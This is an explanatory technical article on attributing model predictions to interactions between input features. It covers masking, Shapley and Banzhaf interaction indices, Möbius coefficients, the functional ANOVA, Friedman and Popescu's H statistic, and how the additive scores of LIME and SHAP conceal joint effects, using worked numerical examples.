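# Attributing Model Predictions to Interactions Between Input Features

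## Feature scores, masking and what counts as an interaction

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's prediction, such as a number for how favourable a film review is. An attribution method divides the input into features (the words of a text, the patches of an image, the columns of a table, the bases of a DNA sequence) and gives each feature a score for its share in the prediction. The explanation is additive, meaning that the scores add up to the model's output or to something close to it.

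Many predictions cannot be split into separate contributions from single features. A word like "not" changes what the next word contributes, and Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, say that a sentiment network needs fixing if it shows no interaction between a negation and the word it modifies. Their other example is reading comprehension, where a good model has to match words in the question to words in the passage. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) gives the example of models that rate how well a caption fits an image, where single-feature values leave out the match between patches and words. Interaction attribution therefore also scores pairs and larger groups of features.

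A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as a patient's diagnosis, while a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour across a dataset. The two can assign different importance to the same pair of features, because a pair that determines one patient's diagnosis may have little effect on average.

### Masking and the value function

Most methods find out what a feature contributes by removing it and running the model again. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 existing methods work this way, including the widely used SHAP and LIME. They say the methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise the results as scores.

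Most models accept only complete inputs, so a feature can't simply be removed. A network that takes a patient's age as an input, for example, must be given some number for it. One option is to train a separate model for every subset of features, but the computation required grows quickly. The usual solution is masking, which replaces the feature with something uninformative. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a vector of zeros in place of a word's numerical representation, a word outside the model's vocabulary, or the feature's average over the training data. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) combines two complete inputs, taking the chosen features' values from one and all other values from the other, which serves as the baseline.

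Another family of methods replaces the masked feature with values from data and averages the model's output over them. Suppose a method masks age in a table that also records years of work experience. It can draw replacement ages from the whole dataset, which will sometimes pair an age of twenty with thirty years of experience, or it can draw only ages that occur together with the experience it has kept. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the first version interventional and the second observational; they are also known as marginal and conditional. Covert and colleagues argue that only the conditional version agrees with the standard axioms of probability, though KernelSHAP, one of the methods in their survey, uses the marginal one. The choice of version affects the scores, sometimes heavily.

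The features left unmasked form a coalition, a term from game theory. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in coalition $S$ remain. $v(\emptyset)$ is the output with everything masked, and $v(N)$, where $N$ is the set of all features, is the original prediction. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ coalitions.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses "Her acting never fails to impress" as its running example. The sentence has six words and therefore 64 coalitions. Masking only "never" changes the model's prediction from positive to negative. The value function must return a single number. For a classifier, *SPEX* uses the logit of the positive class, which is the raw score before the model converts it to a probability. For models that write text, it measures how probable the model's answer to the full input remains when parts of that input are masked.

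### The Shapley value

Once there is a value function, explaining a prediction resembles an older problem in economics, that of dividing the earnings of a group among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described his solution as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Translated to features, the procedure starts with everything masked, unmasks the features one at a time in a random order, and records how much the output changes when feature $i$ appears. The average of that change over all possible orders is the feature's Shapley value:

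$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the weight a coalition gets when features arrive in random order. A feature is equally likely to arrive in any of the $n$ positions, so each coalition size gets a total weight of $1/n$, split equally among the coalitions of that size. Weighting all coalitions equally, whatever their size, gives a different score, the Banzhaf value.

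The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms together:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score.
- Linearity: the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the scores for each.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.

Some accounts list only three axioms. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics applies the efficiency axiom to every coalition that carries the whole value of the game, which also covers players who add nothing. Adding such a player to the coalition gives another coalition that carries the whole value. The scores in both coalitions have the same sum, so the added player's score must be zero.

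### A worked example: "never fails"

Kang and colleagues report that single-feature methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails" in the sentence about the acting. A smaller example with invented numbers shows how this happens. A sentiment model receives the two words "never fails". Its output is 0 with both words masked, −1 with only "never" present, −1 with only "fails" present, and 2 with both present.

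The two words can be added in either order. If "never" comes first, it changes the output from 0 to −1, a contribution of −1. If it comes second, it changes the output from −1 to 2, a contribution of +3. The average is +1, and the same arithmetic gives +1 for "fails". These averages are correct, and they add up to 2, as efficiency requires. But a reader would suppose from them that "fails" is a mildly favourable word, when on its own it lowers the output by 1 and its score is positive only because of its combination with "never". A model in which each word contributed +1 by itself, and the two together +2, would produce the same scores.

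What separates these two models is the discrete derivative. For features $i$ and $j$ and a coalition $T$ that contains neither, it is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

It measures how much adding $i$ changes the contribution of $j$. If the two do not interact, $j$ adds the same amount with or without $i$, and the result is zero. For "never fails", with $T$ empty, the value is 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4. For the model in which each word contributes +1, the value is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

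In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) call the interaction positive when the derivative is above zero and negative when it is below. The sign shows whether the words' joint effect is larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects, not whether the words are favourable. If "superb" and "brilliant" each raised a review's score by 3 but together raised it by only 4, their interaction would be −2 because the words are partly redundant, even though both are favourable.

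### Möbius coefficients and order

The discrete derivative depends on the coalition $T$ against which it is taken. The Möbius coefficient removes that dependence by letting $T$ be empty, and it extends to groups of any size:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

The coefficient of $S$ is the part of the output that appears only when every feature in $S$ is present, after subtracting what smaller groups within $S$ contribute. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend. In the two-word example, the coefficients are −1 for "never", −1 for "fails" and +4 for the pair.

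These coefficients fully determine the value function, because the value of any coalition is the sum of the coefficients of all the groups inside it. In this example, −1 − 1 + 4 gives the output of 2. Tsai and colleagues describe the same fact by writing any value function as a weighted sum of simple functions, each of which equals 1 when a certain group is fully present and 0 otherwise. The Möbius coefficients are the weights.

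*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) derives a feature's Shapley value from the Möbius coefficients by dividing the coefficient of every group that contains the feature by the group's size and summing the results. "Never" therefore gets −1 from its own coefficient and half of the pair's 4, for a total of +1. This equal split can credit a feature that does nothing by itself. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) gives a two-feature example in which one feature contributes $x_1$ alone, the other contributes nothing alone, and the two together add a further term $I$. The Möbius coefficients are $x_1$, 0 and $I$, while the Shapley values are $x_1 + I/2$ and $I/2$.

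The order of an interaction is the number of features in it, so "never fails" is an interaction of order two. An interaction of order three is needed when single features and pairs don't fully account for the model's score. The phrase "never fails to disappoint" is an example, with "to" always kept and the numbers again invented.

| Words kept | Output $v$ | Möbius coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
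| never | −1 | −1 |
| fails | −1 | −1 |
| disappoint | −2 | −2 |
| never, fails | 2 | 4 |
| never, disappoint | 1 | 4 |
| fails, disappoint | 1 | 4 |
| all three | −3 | −11 |

Each pair reads as a cancelled negative and has a coefficient of +4. The pair coefficients and the three single-word coefficients sum to 8, but the whole phrase is a complaint with an output of −3, so the third-order coefficient is −11. The discrete derivative of "never" and "fails" also changes sign with its surroundings. It is +4 when "disappoint" is masked and −3 − 1 − 1 − 2 = −7 when "disappoint" is present. Because the interaction between these two words has no single value, several interaction indices exist that average the derivative over coalitions in different ways.

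Here even the scores for single words depend on how the contributions are averaged. The word "never" contributes −1, +3, +3 and −4 to the four coalitions it can join. The Shapley-weighted average of these is −2/3, and the Banzhaf value, which weights them equally, is +1/4.

Whether features interact also depends on the scale of the output. For example, a classifier's logit might be 0 with two words masked, 1 with only one present and 2 with both. On that scale the words do not interact. Converted to probabilities, the same four outputs are about 0.50, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88, and the discrete derivative is −0.08, because probabilities flatten out as they approach 1. Interactions are defined relative to a value function, so a reported interaction means little unless the report also states what that function measures.

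### Interactions in the model, in the world and in the data

*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) gives a definition from statistics that does not need masking. A function has an interaction between two variables if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Without such an interaction, the function can be written as a sum of two parts, one that does not depend on the first variable and one that does not depend on the second. Similarly, a function has no third-order interaction between three variables if it can be written as a sum of three parts, each of which does not depend on a different one of the variables.

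The definition applies to the function as a whole, and Friedman and Popescu warn against inferring interactions from a model's individual components. Their models are sums of rules taken from decision trees. Even when individual rules test two variables together, the rules can combine so that the variables' joint effect shrinks or disappears.

They also distinguish the model from the real-world relationship it approximates. Even a very accurate model can contain large interactions that the true relationship lacks, usually because inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose house prices rise with floor area along a curve, and the number of rooms has no effect once the area is known. Because bigger houses have more rooms, a model can fit the curve with floor area alone, or nearly as well with rules that combine area and rooms. An attribution method may then correctly report an interaction between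 area and rooms in the model, even though the two don't interact in determining actual prices.

Correlation between features is easy to confuse with interaction, but correlation is a property of the input data, while interaction is a property of a function. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, illustrate the difference with a model that predicts house prices from longitude, latitude and proximity to the ocean. Longitude and latitude interact, because each is of limited use alone but together they fix the location and are highly predictive. Proximity to the ocean is useful alone, but the model can do without it because it depends on longitude and latitude, which already determine it.

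König and colleagues are more interested in the data than in any one model, so their value function measures how much of the variation in the target a set of features can explain. They construct a case in which the effects of interaction and correlation on these values cancel. The target is $Y = X_1 + X_2 + cX_1X_2$, where both features are normally distributed with variance 1. In one version $c$ is zero and the features are uncorrelated, and in the other $c$ is $\sqrt{6}$ and the correlation is 0.5. The product term raises what the features explain jointly relative to the sum of what they explain separately, and the correlation lowers it because each feature partly stands in for the other. In both versions, either feature alone explains half of the variance and the two together explain all of it. Every coalition therefore has the same value in both versions, so these values cannot show which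 version has the strong interaction.

Conditional masking brings correlations in the data into the value function, whereas masking with a fixed baseline does not. For example, a model might add two features that each have mean zero and are always equal. For an input where both are 1, conditional masking gives an output of 2 whether one feature or both are kept, and 0 when neither is. The discrete derivative is therefore 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, even though the model contains no interaction.

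## Interactions in statistics and game theory before deep learning, 1948–2008

Statisticians and game theorists each developed a way to measure interactions, and the two lines of work began independently. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trace the statistical line to a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding. His decomposition writes a function $f$ of $n$ features as a sum of simpler functions:

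$$f(x) = f_\emptyset + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots + f_N(x)$$

The constant $f_\emptyset$ is the function's average. Each $f_i$ is a main effect, which depends on one feature; each $f_{ij}$ is the interaction of a pair; and so on, up to a term for all features together. Statisticians call this decomposition the functional ANOVA, after the classical analysis of variance (ANOVA), a different method that tests for differences between group averages.

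### The condition that makes the decomposition unique

The equation alone does not determine the terms. The textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* points out that one could choose the first main effect arbitrarily, and the sum would still equal $f$ if the last term, which contains all the features, made up the difference.

The problem also arises with sensible-looking terms. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) considers models that combine main effects with a product term. The function $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ seems to have two main effects and an interaction, but it equals $(x_1+1)(x_2+1) - 1$, which seems to have no main effects. We can't tell from the output which reading is right, because the two expressions are equal for every input.

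For independent features, the remedy is to require that every term average to zero over each of its own features, whatever values its other features take:

$$\int f_S(x_S)\, p_i(x_i)\, dx_i = 0 \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability density of feature $i$. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues call this the vanishing condition in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023). It ensures that every term except the constant has mean zero and that no two terms are correlated. Only one set of terms satisfies it, and each term can be computed from the lower-order ones. The main effect of a feature is the average output with that feature held fixed, minus the overall average. The interaction of a pair is the average output with both features held fixed, minus the two main effects and the overall average.

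Because the terms are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of $f$. The mathematician Ilya Sobol' used this in 1993 to measure importance. His index for a group of features is the share of the variance of $f$ that comes from the group's term, $\mathrm{Var}(f_S)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$.

### The product of two coin flips

Let $f = x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output is 1 in a quarter of cases, so the constant term is 1/4. The average output rises to 1/2 when $x_1$ is 1 and falls to 0 when $x_1$ is 0, so the main effect of $x_1$ is +1/4 in the first case and −1/4 in the second. The same holds for $x_2$. The interaction is the output minus the constant term and both main effects.

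| $x_1, x_2$ | $f$ | $f_\emptyset$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_{12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 |

The variance of $f$ is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The main effects and the interaction each always equal 1/4 or −1/4, so each has variance 1/16 and a Sobol' share of one third.

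The interaction depends only on whether the two features agree, so it is an exclusive-or (XOR) function shifted to have mean zero. Lengerich and colleagues show that the logical OR of the same features has the same interaction with the opposite sign. Under this definition, AND and OR are both XOR plus main effects, so a modeller who reports an "AND interaction" is partly describing the main effects.

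The shares also depend on how often each value occurs. If each feature is 1 with probability $p$, the interaction's share of the variance is $(1-p)/(1+p)$. For the same function, that share is about 5% when $p$ is 0.9 and about 82% when $p$ is 0.1.

The table is also related to the Möbius coefficients of a single prediction. Ferrere and colleagues note that when features are independent, the terms at a given input are the Möbius coefficients of a value function that averages the output over the masked features. At the input (1, 1), these coefficients are 1/4 for each feature and 1/4 for the pair. If masked features are set to zero instead, the coefficients are 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair.

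### Dependent features

In 2004, the statistician Giles Hooker used the functional ANOVA to measure how strongly any set of variables interacts inside a black-box model. This version assumed independent features, but real features are usually dependent. Suppose that in the example above $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree 80% of the time, so that (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 0.4 and the two mixed inputs each have probability 0.1. The terms in the table still satisfy the vanishing condition, because each feature on its own is still a fair coin flip. But the interaction is now +1/4 in 80% of cases, so it averages 0.15 instead of zero. The constant is still 1/4, although the average output has risen to 0.4.

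In 2007 Hooker replaced the condition with a weaker one that uses the joint density $p$ of all the features:

$$\int f_S(x_S)\, p(x)\, dx_i\, dx_{N \setminus S} = 0 \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

Each term must still average to zero over each of its own features, but the average now gives more weight to combinations of feature values that occur more often. Each term is therefore uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own features. For example, the interaction of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is uncorrelated with any function of $x_1$ alone, but the two main effects may be correlated with each other. Statisticians call this hierarchical orthogonality. Ferrere and colleagues find the idea in earlier work by Stone (1994) and Huang (1998), and credit Hooker with turning it into an optimisation problem and naming the result the generalised functional ANOVA.

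In the example, the new condition gives a constant of 0.4, main effects of ±1/4 as before, and an interaction of +0.1 when the features agree and −0.4 when they differ. The total variance is now 0.24. Each main effect has variance 0.0625 and the interaction has 0.04. The remaining 0.075 comes from the correlation between the main effects and belongs to neither feature alone, so Sobol' shares no longer add up to one unless an analyst decides how to divide it.

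Hooker made the change because common diagnostics for dependent inputs can give too much weight to a function's behavior in regions of very low probability. An example of an input in such a region is a twenty-year-old with thirty years of work experience. A model has seen little or no data there, so its output may be a poor extrapolation.

The generalised decomposition also avoids the false interaction that conditional masking produces when a model only adds two correlated features. If both have mean zero and neither is an exact copy of the other, Hooker's conditions give no interaction, because the two features by themselves already satisfy them. Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024), in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function*, object that the generalised functional ANOVA does not guarantee this result for $x_1 + x_2$. Since this result is the only solution when the decomposition is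 unique, the objection can hold only when it is not, as when one feature is an exact copy of the other.

The terms were harder to compute than to define. Lengerich and colleagues gave an exact method for models built from decision trees, whose pair effects form tables of numbers. The algorithm subtracts the weighted average of each row and column from the table, adds it to the matching main effect, and repeats until every row and column averages to zero, without changing the model's output. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gave a closed formula for categorical features with any form of dependence, and *Generalized Functional ANOVA* extended the approach to continuous features whose density stays between two positive bounds. Both methods weight each combination by the inverse of its probability. In the example, the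 interaction has size 0.1 where the probability is 0.4, and size 0.4 where the probability is 0.1.

### Friedman and Popescu's H statistic

Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu offered a more practical measure in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It uses partial dependence, which is the model's average output over the data when an analyst fixes one or more features at chosen values. Let $F_j$ and $F_k$ be the partial dependence on features $j$ and $k$ separately and $F_{jk}$ the partial dependence on both, each shifted to have mean zero. If the two features do not interact, $F_{jk}$ equals $F_j + F_k$. The H statistic measures the departure from that equality over the $M$ rows of the data:

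$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{M} \left[F_{jk}(x_{rj}, x_{rk}) - F_j(x_{rj}) - F_k(x_{rk})\right]^2}{\sum_{r=1}^{M} F_{jk}^2(x_{rj}, x_{rk})}$$

For the product of two independent coin flips, the numerator is the variance of the interaction and the denominator is the variance of $f$, so $H^2$ is 1/3, the same as the Sobol' share. The two measures differ once the model has other features, because the denominator of $H^2$ covers only the joint effect of the pair. Suppose a model computes $10x_3 + 0.1(x_1 - \tfrac12)(x_2 - \tfrac12)$, again with independent coin flips. The first two features have no main effects, so their joint effect is all interaction and $H^2$ is 1, its maximum, although the pair accounts for only about 0.0025% of the variance of the output. Friedman and Popescu recognised this and suggested dividing by the variance of the whole model's output when the aim is to find influential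 interactions.

Herbinger and colleagues add that nobody has established which values of H count as high. They also point out that when features are correlated, partial dependence evaluates the model on unrealistic combinations of feature values, the problem that led Hooker to his weaker condition.

H is rarely exactly zero even where no interaction exists, because a model fitted to a finite sample picks up accidental interactions. Friedman and Popescu therefore estimate how large H would be by chance. They fit a model that cannot contain interactions, add its shuffled errors back to its predictions to make artificial datasets, and repeat the whole fitting procedure on each dataset. They then subtract the average H across these datasets from the original value.

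They tried this on 5,000 artificial observations with 100 features, of which only eight affected the target, including a three-way interaction among the first three features and a pair interaction between the fourth and fifth. The corrected statistics detected both interactions and showed none for features six to ten. This is good evidence that the method works on a function with strong interactions, but the simulation drew the features independently, so it did not test correlated features, for which partial dependence is least reliable. For correlated features, they proposed changing how the trees grow, with a bonus for splitting again on a variable already used higher up the same branch. This makes rules less likely to combine two variables merely because they carry similar information.

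Another method from the same period compares models instead of examining one. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues train one model without restrictions and another that cannot use a particular interaction, then check whether the restricted model predicts worse. This comes closer to testing whether the interaction is needed to model the data, but it requires more training.

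### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

Game theorists had no data distribution to average over. They started from a value function and asked how much a group of players gains by acting together. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens gave an answer in 1999, which Tsai and colleagues restate for machine learning. It takes the discrete derivative, extended from pairs to a group $S$ of any size and written $\Delta_S v(T)$, and averages it over all coalitions $T$ that contain no member of $S$. The Shapley interaction index is

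$$I^{\mathrm{Sh}}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|S|-|T|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\, \Delta_S v(T)$$

and the Banzhaf interaction index is

$$I^{\mathrm{Bz}}(S) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-|S|}} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \Delta_S v(T)$$

The Shapley weights result from treating $S$ as a single player and letting the players arrive in random order. The Banzhaf index weights all coalitions equally, so medium-sized coalitions carry most of the total weight because there are far more of them. For a single feature, the two formulas reduce to the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value.

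In "never fails to disappoint", the discrete derivative of "never" and "fails" was +4 with "disappoint" masked and −7 with it present. With three features, the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices weight these two cases equally, so both give −1.5. With more features, the indices can differ greatly. For example, a rule might output 1 if all twenty of its conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The derivative for any two conditions is then 1 when the other eighteen are present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley interaction index for the pair is 1/19, or about 0.05, while the Banzhaf index is 1/262,144.

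Linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom carry over from single features to groups, but many indices satisfy them. Grabisch and Roubens added a recursive axiom to settle the choice. For a pair, it sets the interaction of $i$ and $j$ equal to the score of $i$ when $j$ is always present minus the score of $i$ when $j$ is always absent. In the example, "never" has a Shapley value of −0.5 when "fails" is always present and +1 when it is always absent, so the interaction is again −1.5. The same rule defines the scores of triples from those of pairs, and so on, so choosing Shapley or Banzhaf values for single features determines the score of every larger group.

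Tsai and colleagues consider this axiom less natural than Shapley's axioms because its main purpose is to force a unique answer. The objection has some weight, although the axiom expresses the ordinary meaning of an interaction. The Shapley interaction index also does not satisfy efficiency, so its scores do not add up to the prediction.

### Models with thousands of inputs

A model with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples. The functional ANOVA has a term for each, and computing each term requires averaging over all the features outside the group. When features are dependent, the analyst also has to estimate their joint distribution, which Herbinger and colleagues describe as still challenging. Hooker's construction involved estimating high-dimensional functions that were not themselves of interest.

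The H statistic needs no density estimate, but computing it requires averaging over the whole dataset at every data point. With 5,000 observations, that is 25 million model evaluations for the joint term of one pair. Friedman and Popescu reduced the work by first discarding features with little influence and then testing which of the rest interact with any other feature. This helps when 8 of 100 columns matter, but much less when a prediction depends on hundreds of words or image patches. Comparing restricted models pair by pair would require training a new model for each pair.

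The game-theoretic indices can explain a single prediction without a dataset if masking uses a fixed baseline. However, computing the index of even one pair exactly requires the model's output on every coalition. This takes about a billion evaluations for 30 features, and for a document of 1,000 words, the number of coalitions has 302 digits.

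## How scores for single features hide interactions, 2016–2023

Two widely used explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, avoid scoring millions of feature groups by scoring only single features. When a model responds to a combination of features, these methods can only reflect that response in the scores of the individual features.

### What LIME and SHAP do with a joint effect

In 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each and fits a linear model to the outputs. The linear model's weights are the feature scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines them as the weights that minimise the linear model's average squared error plus a penalty on large weights.

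Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP in 2017. Its scores are Shapley values, which its KernelSHAP variant gets by fitting a linear model to the outputs for different coalitions of features, giving the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) classifies LIME and SHAP by the choice each depends on. LIME needs a definition of which altered inputs count as near the original, and SHAP needs a rule for the output when a feature is absent. Both fit a model with a term for each feature but none for pairs of features.

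The "never fails" example, with outputs of 0, −1, −1 and 2, shows the effect. If LIME weights all four coalitions equally and uses no penalty, the best linear model has a constant of −1 and a weight of +1 for each word. It predicts −1 with both words masked, 0 with either word alone and 1 with both, so every prediction is wrong by 1. The fit explains a third of the variance in the outputs. KernelSHAP also gives each word +1, but its regression must match the output exactly when both words are masked and when neither is. It is therefore wrong only for the single words, where it predicts +1 and the model returns −1.

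Lundberg and Lee argued that Shapley values are the only additive scores with certain desirable properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) corrects their proofs where necessary and establishes a version of the result. The properties are local accuracy (the scores add up to the prediction), missingness (an absent feature gets zero), and restricted forms of symmetry and consistency. Consistency means that a feature's score can't fall if its contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. The theorem shows how to divide a prediction among single features under these rules, but it doesn't show whether that division explains how the model works.

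### Why the Shapley value splits joint effects equally

The rule that the Shapley value divides each Möbius coefficient equally among the members of its group follows from the four axioms. Any value function is a sum of simple games $u_S$, weighted by its Möbius coefficients, where $u_S(T)$ is 1 if coalition $T$ contains all of $S$ and 0 otherwise:

$$v(T) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{S \neq \emptyset} m(S)\, u_S(T)$$

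Consider one game $u_S$ by itself. Features outside $S$ never change its value, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. The members of $S$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to 1, so each member gets $1/|S|$. Linearity then allows us to add up the games:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

The random orders in the definition of the Shapley value give the same rule. As features arrive one at a time, the coefficient $m(S)$ enters the output when the last member of $S$ arrives. Each member is equally likely to be last, so each receives the whole coefficient in $1/|S|$ of the orders.

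For "never" in "never fails to disappoint", the rule gives −1 + 2 + 2 − 11/3 = −2/3, which combines two positive and two negative effects into one small negative score.

The Banzhaf value also gives each member of a pair half of the pair's coefficient, but it gives each member of a triple only a quarter. In general, each member of a set $S$ gets $m(S)/2^{|S|-1}$, because all the other members are present in a fraction $1/2^{|S|-1}$ of coalitions. LIME with equal weights and no penalty gives the same scores. Efficiency fails because the members of a triple together receive only three quarters of its coefficient.

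### Different games with the same scores

If two features each have a Shapley value of +1, the pair's coefficient can be any number, as long as the two single coefficients account for the rest of each value. In all four games below, "never" and "fails" each have a Shapley value of +1.

| Pair coefficient | "never" alone | "fails" alone | Both words | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −1 | −1 | 2 | two negative words cancel |
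| +2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | both words are needed |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | the effects add up |
| −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | either word is enough |

A reader can't recover the model's value function from the scores alone, and the information lost grows quickly with the number of features. For 20 features, the value function has 1,048,575 values besides $v(\emptyset)$, while the explanation has only 20 scores.

The last row is a case of redundancy. Suppose a spam filter outputs 1 if an email contains "lottery" or "winner" and 0 if it contains neither. If an email contains both words, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Removing one word at a time gives each a score of zero, because the other word still triggers the filter. Someone using only this second method would conclude that neither word affected the result.

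Removing one feature from the full input subtracts, in full, every coefficient that involves it. For the spam filter, the coefficients are 1, 1 and −1, so each word gets 1 − 1 = 0. For "never fails", each word gets −1 + 4 = 3, and the two scores add up to 6 for a prediction of 2 because both include the pair's coefficient of 4.

Suppose instead that the filter outputs 1 only if both words are present. The Shapley values are again 1/2 each, but removing either word now takes the output to 0, so the removal scores are 1 each. With ten words, an "any of these" rule and an "all of these" rule both give Shapley values of 1/10, even though a sender trying to get past the filter has to remove all ten words under the first rule and any one of them under the second. The removal scores do distinguish the two rules, but they sum to 0 and 10 rather than to the prediction of 1.

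### Measuring what the Shapley value leaves out

In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) proposed reporting each Shapley value with a measure of how much of the feature's behaviour it misses. One of their examples is an invented rule that admits an applicant if $f = g + d - 2dg$ is above zero, where $g$ is −1 for male applicants and 1 for others, and $d$ is 1 or −1 for the two departments. An applicant with $g = 1$ and $d = 1$ gets 0 and is rejected, while a male applicant to the same department gets 2 and is admitted. If both variables are independent and average zero, the KernelSHAP scores for the rejected applicant are 0 for gender and 0 for department. Gender adds +1 when the department is unknown and −1 when it is known, so the two contributions cancel and the gender score does not show the discrimination.

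Another example compares two models at the input (1, 1, 1), with independent features that each average zero:

$$f_1 = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \qquad\qquad f_2 = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$$

Both models output 3, and KernelSHAP gives each of the three features a score of 1 in both. But raising $x_2$ by one adds 1 to the first model's output and 2 to the second's.

To compute a residual, Kumar and colleagues place the coalitions at the corners of a cube. Each edge joins two coalitions that differ by one feature and is labeled with the change in output when that feature is added. For a feature $i$, they keep the changes on the edges where $i$ is added and set the others to zero. They then use least squares to find the value function $v_i$ whose edge changes are closest to this list. Ari Stern and Alexander Tettenhorst had shown that $v_i(N)$ is the Shapley value of $i$. The residual is the difference between the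 list and the edge changes of $v_i$.

For "never" in "never fails", the list contains −1 for being added first, +3 for being added after "fails", and two zeros. The closest $v_i$ is 0 for no words, 0 for "never", −1 for "fails" and 1 for both, which gives the familiar score of 1. The residual is +1 or −1 on each of the four edges. In the additive game in the third row of the table, the residual is zero.

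A feature's residual is zero exactly when the feature adds the same amount to every coalition. Residuals can also be computed for sets of features. In the second model above, $x_2$ and $x_3$ each have a nonzero residual, but $x_1$ and the set $\{x_2, x_3\}$ both have a zero residual, so $x_2$ and $x_3$ interact only with each other.

The meaning of a residual depends on how features are masked. With interventional masking, Kumar and colleagues prove that a set of features has a zero residual if the model is the sum of a function of that set and a function of the remaining features. With conditional masking, their proof also requires the set to be independent of the remaining features in the data. For example, if the model is $x_1 + 3x_2$ and the two features are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation $\alpha$, the conditional scores at the input (1, 1) are $1 + \alpha$ and $3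 - \alpha$. Both residuals have size $2\alpha$, although the model contains no interaction.

They also tested the method on a decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the hour and the light level. The average prediction over the data is 0.24, and the prediction for one reading, with the hour at 10 and the light at 320, is 0.01. Learning the light level first raises the expected prediction by 0.16, but learning it after the hour lowers it by 0.24. The Shapley value of light is the average of these two changes, −0.04, which makes light seem unimportant. The large residual indicates that this average hides two opposing effects.

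Computing exact residuals requires the model's output for every coalition of features, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features. A large residual for one feature doesn't show which features it interacts with, and finding them requires computing residuals for sets of features. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether residuals help people make better decisions, and they warn that people may misread residuals as they misread Shapley values.

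### What users can't infer from complete scores

Critics of additive scores often cite the impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues, published in a journal in 2024. The theorems concern how a model's output would change if a single feature moved a little from its current value. Suppose two loan models depend only on income. Both output 0.3 at a baseline income of 20,000 and 0.6 at the applicant's income of 50,000, so both give income a SHAP score of +0.3. The first model's output rises steadily with income, while the second's peaks at 40,000 and then falls. A small raise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second.

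The main theorem generalises this example to methods that are complete (another name for efficient) and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a line from a baseline to the input. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, that some baseline values lie outside the range in question, and that the class of possible models includes models with any given behaviour inside the range and piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size form such a class.

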